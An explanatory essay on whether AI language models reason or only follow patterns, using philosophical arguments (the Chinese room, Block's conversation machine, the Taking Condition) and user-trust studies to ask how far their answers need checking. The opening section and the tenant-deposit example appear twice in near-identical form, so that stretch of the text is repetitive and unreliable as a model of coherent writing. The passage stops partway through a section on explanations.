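# Whether AI language models reason or only follow rules and patterns, and what this means for checking their answers

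## The dispute and the systems it is about

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People have argued for years over whether the models reason or only reproduce patterns from their training text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the debate "starkly polarized", with one researcher finding genuine intelligence in the same system that another regards as a pattern-matching device. Many users base their views about checking answers on the side they favour. Those who think a model only reproduces patterns say someone must check everything it writes, while those who think it reasons say checking may be unnecessary.

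The dispute matters in ordinary cases, such as when a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord was allowed to keep her deposit. Within seconds, she gets a well-written reply that sets out the rule, applies it to her dates, answers the landlord's likely objection, and cites a statute and two court decisions. She can rely on the reply and write to the landlord, or she can first spend an evening looking up the statute and the decisions. She can't tell from the reply which to do, because a sound answer would look the same as one that cites a court decision that doesn't exist.

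The references help her only if she opens them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, cites earlier experiments which found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak.

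## The dispute and the systems it is about

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People have disagreed for years about whether the models reason or only reproduce patterns from the text they learned from. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) call the disputes "starkly polarized", with one researcher finding genuine intelligence in the same system that another regards as a pattern-matching device. Many users conclude that someone must check everything a model writes if it only reproduces patterns, but that perhaps nobody needs to if it reasons.

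Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit, and she asks a chatbot whether he is allowed to. Within seconds it gives a well-written reply that explains the rule, applies it to her dates, answers the landlord's likely objection, and cites a statute and two court decisions. She can rely on the reply and write to the landlord, or she can first spend an evening looking up the statute and the decisions. She cannot tell from the reply whether she needs to check it, because a sound answer would look the same as one that cites a court decision that does not exist.

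The references help her only if she opens them, and they may make her less inclined to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, cites earlier experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. People whose work depends on accuracy miss errors too. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job over quotations that an AI had made up. Axios also notes that double-checking can take up the time the tool saved.

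A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular chatbots, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title that sounded plausible but was wrong. Verification means testing an output against something other than the output, such as a source, a calculation, a program test or a proof checker, so rereading the answer and finding it convincing does not count.

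### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In Millière and Buckner's example, the token "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes new probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete. The software produced the tenant's reply this way, including the case names.

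The software often picks somewhat randomly among the more likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

The probabilities come from the network's weights. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, and passes a value based on the total to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in a real text, then adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever the model has of the rules of grammar or the law on deposits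 is in these weights, and no programmer wrote it in.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network use other tokens in the text when it processes a given one. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class" rather than "student".

Developers train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

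Post-training turns the base model into something a tenant can consult. Developers first train it on sample requests paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. The score can come from several places, and two matter most here:

- Human ratings. People compare answers and say which they prefer, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms for this "preference selection", among other jobs.
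- Checkable tasks. The model attempts a maths problem with a known solution, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests, and a computer can mark the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as a method for tasks that require factual correctness.

A rater can prefer a wrong answer, but whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how well it reads. Questions like the tenant's rarely come with a known correct answer to check against.

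### Reasoning models and the software around them

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to think step by step. The models then wrote out intermediate steps before answering, and this text is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, produce it without being asked because developers have trained them to. The model generates the chain of thought one token at a time, like its other output. Each token is added to the model's input, which includes the whole chain by the time the model produces its final answer.

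Developers use mental terms to describe what their models do. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trains its reasoning models "to think before they answer", and that through reinforcement learning they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Much of the dispute is about whether "think" is the right word.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean, which is correct. Its chain of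 thought was not rigorous, since it included the claim that a candle gets ground down as it burns. The sugar-cube reply is more instructive for the tenant because it shows that a wrong answer can also come with an argument.

A user would probably not see the raw chain of thought behind the answer she receives. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of it, which she can expand on the screen. How far either the summary or the raw chain of thought reflects what produced the answer is a separate question.

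A model is different from the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and links to other applications. A search tool fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so that when the model writes about a statute, it can use the statute's text to predict the next token. Other tools run code, keep notes between steps, or pass a proof to a checker. Developers call a model an agent when they give it such tools and let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

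A claim about what "the tool" does may refer to the network alone, the network plus its chain of thought, or the whole product. None of the three chatbots that gave the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation had searched the web. A chatbot that did search could have copied the title from a library catalogue, so a correct answer would have shown little about the network's ability to reason.

### Two everyday inferences

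The practical conclusions that people draw from the dispute can be set out as two short arguments. The first, inference A, runs:

1. The tool only follows rules or patterns.
2. What only follows rules or patterns cannot be trusted.
3. So a person must check every output by hand.

Inference B runs the other way:

1. The tool reasons.
2. What reasons can be trusted.
3. So people can stop checking.

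Few people state either in full. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges and their staff in England and Wales, comes close to A. It says that a chatbot's output is what the model predicts to be "the most likely combination of words", which need not be the most accurate answer, and that judges and staff must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. It adds that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". It also gives reasons for caution that don't depend on how the model produces text, including invented citations and training material that leans towards American and historic law. But it accepts that judges may find a chatbot useful for summaries, or for recalling material they would recognise as correct.

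Inference B also resembles some published claims. *What Is AI Reasoning?*, by the chip maker NVIDIA, says that reasoning models "think before speaking" and so take longer, but offer "a high degree of accuracy". This is close to the second premise, though NVIDIA does not tell anyone to stop checking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in a remark that the news site The Decoder quoted and disputed: "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." If that were true, a checker would have no invented facts to find.

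More often B shows in what people do. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers with an AI adviser. In the second half of the experiment, participants knew each candidate's rating for personality fit, which strongly affected the correct decision, and they knew that the AI lacked it. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who also saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long one. The effect is modest, and agreeing with an adviser is not quite the same as choosing not to check it, since participants had nowhere to look anything up. Still, seeing the reasoning made people more likely to agree with the AI even though they had better information.

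Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates AI answers to entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them to solve easily themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and participants judged whether each was correct. They accepted 57.3% of answers shown alone, 58.5% of those shown with a summary of the reasoning trace, which is the form most users see, and 64.5% of those shown with the full trace. The researchers conclude that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but in their data the full trace mainly increased acceptance of correct answers, from 61% to 76%. Acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the same table, rose only from about 53% to 55%. With 25 people in each group, none of these differences is strong evidence.

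Informed people still disagree about which of the first premises is true. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, includes several researchers' answers to the question. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," said Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. He was discussing the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry that one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models had solved in May.

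Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who co-wrote the study of exam problems, accepts the result but rejects the description. His working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training material, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words need not mean much as long as they make the right continuation more likely. He said of the models that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm" their answers seem to follow.

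Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has worked in AI since the 1980s, says of chain of thought, "It works. It improves things." But she adds that the text does not necessarily match what goes on inside the model, and that much of it can be cut without loss.

The three agree that the models get hard things right, but disagree about what kind of process produces these successes and how much that matters. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away. Mitchell thinks the importance of the process depends on how the model is used, but in research she wants more than a correct result. She wants "the right answer for the right reason", because that is what would let people trust the models. Her view ties trust to the kind of process behind an answer, as the second premise does in both inferences.

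## What "follow rules", "match patterns" and "reason" mean

Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason, and Kambhampati places them somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. Nobody can test either remark without deciding what the words mean. Philosophers argued about these words long before language models existed, mostly with people and animals in mind, and their definitions are easiest to judge against awkward cases. This section uses five: a pocket calculator, a chess program that searches ahead, a child reciting her times tables, a student who copies a worked method from a textbook with the numbers changed, and a language model answering the tenant's question about her deposit.

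### Following a rule

English-speaking children say "an apple" and "a pear" years before anyone mentions vowels to them. Their speech fits the schoolbook rule. When a foreign learner stops to check whether the next word begins with a vowel sound, the rule also guides her, because her knowledge of it is part of why she says "an". Fitting a rule is easy, since even a falling stone fits the law of gravity, and any finite stretch of behaviour fits some rule if there is no limit on how complicated the rule can be.

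Wittgenstein worried about how to tell which rule a person is following, and Saul Kripke turned the worry into an argument in a 1982 book about him. Suppose a man has never added numbers as large as 57. His answers so far fit addition, but they also fit a rule of adding when both numbers are below 57 and answering 5 otherwise. His past answers can't settle which rule he was following, and Kripke's sceptic argues that no other fact about him does either. A more ordinary form of the problem arises whenever someone tests a language model. A thousand correct sums show that its outputs fit addition on those sums, but it may still go wrong on longer numbers.

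In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a system has a rule built into its architecture if, other things being equal, whenever it has a representation that meets the "if" part of the rule, it goes on to produce one that meets the "then" part. The rule need not be written down anywhere, inside the system or outside it. The system only has to be such that it would behave this way if nothing interfered from a lower level, such as a shortage of memory or an injury. They imagine someone who reasons normally, except that a certain blow to the head makes him conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus. A sceptic could say that he follows a strange rule with a clause about the blow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead call the episode a performance error, because its cause lies in his neurons and has no psychological explanation.

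A system can therefore have a rule built in and still break it most of the time. This reasonably describes some people with aphasia, who keep their competence in English while brain damage stops them from speaking. Defending a machine this way is riskier, because the defence will excuse any failure unless somebody can identify what stopped the machine from following the rule.

Engineers designed the calculator's procedure for carrying digits, and the circuits execute it, so the rule uncontroversially guides the output. The same is true of the chess program and the rule for how a bishop moves. But no programmer wrote down how a language model should answer a question about deposits. The model does follow rules that people wrote for the multiplying and adding in every unit of the network. However, Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points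 out that such common principles hold at a lower level than the one at which a network does its task, and that the principles of solid-state physics hold at a lower level still. If "it only follows rules" refers to the arithmetic, it is true of every language model and of both its right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone identify which answers to worry about.

Critics of language models usually complain that the models don't follow rules. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that the models reason partly because the process that generates the text "lacks explicit logical rules" and runs on correlations in data. Millière and Buckner report the same objection from other sceptics, who think the models rely on shallow resemblance to memorised examples instead of rule-governed steps. According to Valaris, in *What Reasoning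 Might Be*, the assumption that reasoning is essentially a matter of following rules dominates the philosophical literature. He rejects it because he thinks reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own take on the evidence. On the usual view, then, following rules counts in favour of the claim that a model reasons. The first premise of inference A, that the tool only follows rules or patterns, therefore combines two claims that support opposite conclusions about whether the tool reasons. If a model applied "if P then Q; P; so Q" correctly every time, whatever P and Q were about, many of its critics would have to withdraw their objection.

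### Matching a pattern

Pattern matching means producing an answer based on its resemblance to training material, so success depends on the content or form being familiar. People use the phrase for quite different processes.

In its simplest sense, "matching patterns" means verbatim recall. A child who says "seven eights are fifty-six" has stored the sentence, and a model that continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be doing much the same. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. But as Millière and Buckner note, they also produce text that appears nowhere in it, so recall can't explain all of their output.

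In a 1981 thought experiment, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds a conversation by recall alone. A person could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Suppose a team picks out all the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, and stores them in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues in this way. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

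If the machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, and that no amount of good conversation guarantees the right kind of process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disagrees and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Block would, though, count a machine's intelligence as its own if its makers had given it general ways of learning and solving problems.

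A language model is far too small to hold the table of conversations that Block's machine relies on. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. If only one in 10³⁰ of them made sense, 10⁵⁰ would remain, and an hour's conversation runs to thousands of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights, less than 10¹². Later models are bigger, but nowhere near big enough. So when a model answers an unfamiliar question, it has to compute the answer, by whatever method, instead of looking it up.

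A more careful sceptic says models interpolate. In statistics, interpolation means making predictions for cases close to the training examples, and extrapolation means making predictions for cases where those examples give little or no support. On this view, a model can answer the tenant because its training data included thousands of deposit disputes, some of them similar to hers, but it should fail on a problem unlike anything in its training. The sceptic's main evidence is that superficial changes to a task's wording or structure can make performance drop sharply.

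Whether a model's success counts as interpolation depends largely on what counts as close to the training text. Suppose the tenant invents a country, makes up a deposit law for it, and asks what follows for a flat there. The question's content is far from anything in the training text, but the text has millions of examples of the same form, in which a rule is applied to a set of facts. If having the same logical form counts as being close, any success can be called interpolation, including a person's success with a textbook syllogism, and the word no longer marks a limitation. The sceptic therefore needs to decide how to measure similarity before the test.

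Sceptics usually say the models lack a general procedure, a computation that works the same way whatever its inputs are about. In Shea's account, which draws the distinction most exactly, a computational step is content-specific if it tends to lead to true or correct results only because of the particular contents of its input and output. For example, a network that labels pictures has learned to go from one region of inputs to "train" and from another to "cherry", and how it labels trains doesn't show how it should label cherries. The inference "All sparrows fly; Abe is a sparrow; so Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because the same step works equally well for any kind of thing and any individual. The step doesn't need variables like x and y, and can operate directly on thoughts about sparrows, provided that it would treat thoughts about landlords in the same way.

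Ordinary computer programs do this by design. In 2021 Shea saw the basic neural network as a large collection of content-specific dispositions, and GPT-3 was one of his examples. But he denied that a whole network works like a lookup table, since later layers can reuse results from earlier ones, and he thought networks could learn general procedures from training. He also didn't regard content-specific computation as a defect. It takes a lot of learning but then gives an answer quickly, while general procedures often need more processing each time. He thinks human concepts play a part in both kinds of computation.

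### Four accounts of reasoning

An argument is a set of statements, one of which is the conclusion. Reasoning, or inference, is the psychological process of moving from some thoughts to another. Philosophers agree that the earlier thoughts have to cause the later one, but that this isn't enough. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Paul Boghossian (2019) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what the first is about, but he hasn't inferred anything.

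Boghossian argues that the man isn't inferring, because he doesn't take his fun to be a reason for believing in the suffering. Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. If the thinker is wrong about the support, the reasoning is bad, but it is still reasoning. Reasoning can also be quick. Someone who wakes up, remembers heavy rain and concludes that the streets have puddles is inferring, and Boghossian holds that they tacitly take the rain to support the conclusion. But an ordinary person, however reckless, couldn't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because they can't see the axioms as supporting it without the proof.

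In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) lists everything that has been called inference, from fully explicit adult reasoning through children and animals to the visual system and the calculator. He counts only what adults and children do as inference, because he wants to tie inference to responsibility. People blame one another for reasoning badly, but not for the associations that come into their heads. He excludes machines because people don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, and at most might hold the designers, builders or users responsible.

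The main difficulty for the Taking Condition goes back to a comic dialogue of 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal. Achilles gets him to grant a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write this down but still does not accept Z. He says he must first grant another statement (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise thinks several million more are to come.

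If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, it looks just like (C), another line in the notebook. Boghossian finds two regresses here, because the thinker seems to need one inference to arrive at the taking and another to get from the taking to the conclusion. He answers the first by saying that basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that whenever such premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. He answers the second with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her general intention controls her stroke without any inference in between. The tennis example is more persuasive than the appeal to intuition, but it supports his opponents' view at least as much. Her intention can presumably produce a backhand because of how she is built and trained, and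 one might say the same of inference.

Carroll's regress also applies to a chain of thought. A model can write out a rule of logic in full before using it, but the written rule is only more input. Whether the next line follows from the rule still depends on how the network processes that input, however many further rules are added to the text.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress by treating the rule as built into the system. They call a step from one thought to another a bare inferential transition when it meets three conditions. First, both thoughts have a sentence-like structure, with parts that combine in a definite way. Second, the system has a built-in logical rule that responds to that structure, as when someone goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow". Third, no other factor is responsible for the step. A device with a built-in routine that took it from "it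 is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule, but it would fail the second condition because that rule is about rain and not logic. For the richer, conscious kind of reasoning that interests Boghossian, they also require the thinker to be disposed to endorse the step.

The account predicts that an inference should respond to evidence, whereas an association should fade only when the two items repeatedly turn up apart. For example, someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that an elaborate prank has deceived her, will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment in which people saw "If p then q" for two and a half seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, between masks that kept them from consciously seeing it. This made q easier for them to process. Showing q in the same way did not make p easier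 to process, although the conditional had brought both to mind. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so the result favours something like a built-in rule.

Shea's distinction is about computation in general, but Millière and Buckner use it to separate inference from association. Used this way, the requirement for inference is weaker, because a general procedure need not be a rule of logic or operate on sentence-like thoughts.

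Cameron Buckner's own account is less demanding still. He means it as a minimum standard for inference, one that animals without language can meet. An animal can make a practical inference by judging how similar its situation is to others, using something like a mental map, and by relying on rules of thumb that suit its environment. Hilary Kornblith calls the piping plover's behavior reasoning, but Boghossian, who borrows the example, doesn't. A nesting plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators away, and it stops doing so for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, will snap at one rolling pellet after another as if each were a fly.

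Several philosophers are trying to close this gap. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, drop the requirements of language and explicit rule-following. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective kind of taking that animals might share with people. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) replaces the sharp line with a continuum from mere causation to conscious inference in words. That seems right about the plover, but we still have to decide where a given system falls on the continuum for a given task.

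### The accounts applied to the five cases

Boghossian explicitly rules out machines, and Shea credits ordinary computers with general procedures. Most of the other verdicts below come from applying the definitions, and the philosophers might dispute some of them.

| Case | Takes the premises to support the conclusion | Has a built-in logical rule | Uses a general procedure | Meets the minimal account |
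|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful |
| Chess program | No | Probably not | Yes, in its search | Arguably |
| Child reciting times tables | No | No | No | No |
| Student copying a method | Only if the steps seem right to her | Yes, in following the instructions | Yes, if the method survives new problems | Yes |
| Language model | No | Open | On some tasks | Plausibly, on some tasks |

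The child gets a "no" in every column because she is reciting, although everyone would say she can reason. If someone asks her for thirteen eights, which isn't in her table, and she adds ten eights to three eights, the verdicts change. Each verdict applies to the process used on one occasion, so a single verdict on a whole system, human or artificial, leaves out these differences.

The calculator makes it hard to rank the accounts in a simple order. It has a fully general procedure for addition, which a plover lacks, but the plover is the better candidate for reasoning on the minimal account because it adjusts its behavior to what it has learned. The calculator's rules are about digits, so they aren't the rules of logic that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account requires. A chess program is more flexible, since it can search from a position that nobody has reached before. If it also scores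 positions with a trained network, that part may be content-specific, and the program as a whole would then be a mixture.

Suppose the student solves 3x + 5 = 20 by imitating the textbook's solution of 2x + 7 = 15, line by line. She is following an instruction of the form "if the problem looks like this, do that". Following it requires a small inference, but it is less clear whether she infers anything about x. Boghossian allows that someone can reason without being able to name the principle behind a step, so long as the premises seem to her to support the conclusion. But he also says that in the most basic cases this sense of support can't come from testimony, so trusting the textbook isn't enough. A teacher could find out by asking her to solve 5 = 20 − 3x, which is the same equation rearranged. If she is lost, she had learned only what the textbook's solution looks like.

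On Boghossian's account, a language model doesn't reason, however well it performs. Millière and Buckner add that if reasoning means revising one's beliefs, and a model has no beliefs, then it can't reason. They leave open whether models make bare inferential transitions, because nobody has established whether a model's internal representations have the sentence-like structure that the definition requires. Direct evidence from inside trained networks supports the view that they use general procedures for some formal tasks, but the evidence is more complicated for models trained on ordinary text. The minimal account is less demanding, but it still requires a model to do more than reproduce memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

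### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Boghossian tests whether a dispute about "inference" is merely verbal by asking what we need the concept for. He doesn't mind if psychologists say that the visual system makes inferences, as long as nobody forgets that a person isn't responsible for them. The dispute about whether a calculator reasons is similarly verbal. Both sides know how it adds and make the same predictions about every sum, so they could settle the dispute by using a different word for each meaning of "reason".

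Whether anyone should ever hold a machine responsible for a bad inference is a normative question, not one about what words mean. Neither experiments nor higher test scores will settle it.

Whether a language model has a general procedure for a given task is an empirical question. If it does, it should still succeed when the subject matter changes but the form of the task stays the same, and researchers should be able to disrupt the procedure for every subject at once by interfering with the relevant part of the network. If the model depends on familiar content, it should do worse as the content gets stranger. Researchers can also run a rough version of the banana test by telling the model that bananas are red in some story, then checking whether its later answers about a fruit stall treat them as red or yellow.

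A single test result is weak evidence that a model has or lacks an ability. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given test. A model can succeed without the competence because its training text included the test questions or close relatives of them, or because some surface feature correlated with the right answers. It can also fail because something unrelated to the task interfered, even though it has the competence.

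Human reasoning also depends on content. People more readily accept an invalid syllogism when its conclusion is believable, and they find a logic puzzle about under-age drinkers easier than the same puzzle about letters and numbers. But in a study that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically faster and more accurately than they judged whether it was believable. Human thinking evidently uses both general rules and familiar content, and the two sometimes interfere with each other. So a system that makes an error because of content may still have a general procedure, but if it does, that procedure alone didn't determine the answer.

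Some of the disagreement among the researchers in Quanta's essay now looks easier to resolve. Kambhampati suspects that the models mostly don't learn the algorithm their answers seem to follow. This is a claim about general procedures, and it could be true of long division but false of syllogisms. Bubeck's remark that a model reasons as a human would is harder to interpret. If he means that it writes out similar steps, anyone can check by reading them. If he means that similar processes produce those steps, a solved geometry problem is evidence for it, but Block's machine shows that good output alone can't establish how a system produced it.

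## Arguments from how the systems are built

Whether a model has a general procedure for a task is a question of fact, but many people try to answer it from the model's design alone. If the design ruled out reasoning, nobody would need to test for it, and every impressive result would need another explanation.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The most common argument runs:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and it produces every answer by doing so.
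2. Predicting the next token takes only knowledge of which tokens tend to follow which.
3. Reasoning takes more than that.
4. So a language model doesn't reason.

Predicting text well can take more than knowing which tokens often follow others. Suppose a training text contains "4,817 + 2,956 =". Hardly any other text includes that sum, so knowing which numbers often follow an equals sign won't help much. A network that adds will predict the next token better, and training strengthens whatever improves the prediction. Training may not produce a network that adds, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

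After "The keys to the cabinet", a system that relied on neighbouring words should prefer "is" rather than "are", because the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure in cases like this. In one experiment they cite, models trained only on text in which every subject stood next to its verb still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

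Millière and Buckner call the next-word argument the redescription fallacy. They say it ignores post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and confuses a system's training objective with a complete description of what the system does. They had already made the second point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), where they compared the argument to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

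*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that "next-token predictor" is already a higher-level description of a model than "number cruncher", and that the reasons for preferring it to "number cruncher" are also reasons for using still higher-level descriptions.

Post-training matters more now than it did when the argument became popular. Floridi and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who says that asking a model who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words would most likely come next, given the statistics of its training text. This describes a base model well, but reinforcement learning on maths problems favours correct solutions whether or not a person would have written them, so the trained model's probabilities no longer estimate how human text continues.

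None of this shows that models do reason, because knowing what a model is made of isn't enough to tell whether it reasons.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and pushes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. His argument can be put in three steps:

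1. A computer program works on symbols by their form alone.
2. A person could carry out any such program without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, much as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

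Defenders of the systems reply don't accept this. The man can correctly answer a question in Chinese about what a story was about, but he has no idea when asked in English. They take this to suggest that his head now holds two systems, and that one system's lack of understanding doesn't show that the other lacks it too. The disagreement rests on intuition, which may be a poor guide at the scale of a real model. If the man worked through GPT-3 by hand, doing one multiplication per weight and one per second, he would need more than 5,000 years to produce a single token.

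Whether Searle is right makes no difference to the tenant. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so if he is right, a system can understand nothing and still answer every question correctly. His argument applies equally to a system that is usually wrong, so it can't help anyone tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. It also bears on reasoning only if reasoning requires understanding, as it presumably does on Boghossian's account. The man in the room follows the rules perfectly, including any general procedure the rulebook contains.

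### Form without meaning

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the sceptics their best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance is involved. The philosophical argument comes mainly from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller:

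1. Meaning connects language to something outside it, including what a speaker wants to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only the form of language.
3. Nobody can learn the connection from form alone.
4. So the model doesn't learn meaning, and readers supply whatever meaning they find in its output.

One reply, which Millière and Buckner trace to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, is that words can refer to things without the speaker's direct contact with them. A pupil who has picked up the name "Cicero" and believes only false things about him still refers to Cicero, because a chain of earlier speakers connects her use of the name to the man. If a model is trained on those speakers' texts, its words might be connected to things in the same way. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend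 anything. Some philosophers answer that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because it ensures that the model continues existing usage, while others drop the requirement for an intention.

Another reply is that meaning doesn't always depend on a link to things in the world. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and its meaning seems to come from its relations to other concepts. Many such relations can be found in text. Millière and Buckner are less sure that statistical correlations between words amount to those relations.

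Post-training also weakens the claim that models receive only form. When people rate answers partly for factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, and some philosophers think this is enough for those states to represent the world. Whether it is enough depends on which theory of meaning is right, and philosophers disagree about that.

The parrot argument identifies a real danger: fluent text leads readers to assume that someone meant it. But when a model invents a court decision, a tenant who reads about it is misled because she understands the sentence. Calling that sentence false treats it as meaningful, at least in the language people share. Whether it also means something to the model is a separate question from whether it is true.

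### Explanations that only look like reasoning

Floridi and colleagues apply the parrot idea to one kind of reasoning, inference to the best explanation. Someone who finds footprints by the window and the laptop missing thinks of several explanations, compares how well each fits the facts, and concludes that there was a burglary. Floridi and colleagues argue that models do nothing like this. A model samples words from learned probabilities, and its output has the form of an explanation because its training text is full of people's explanations.

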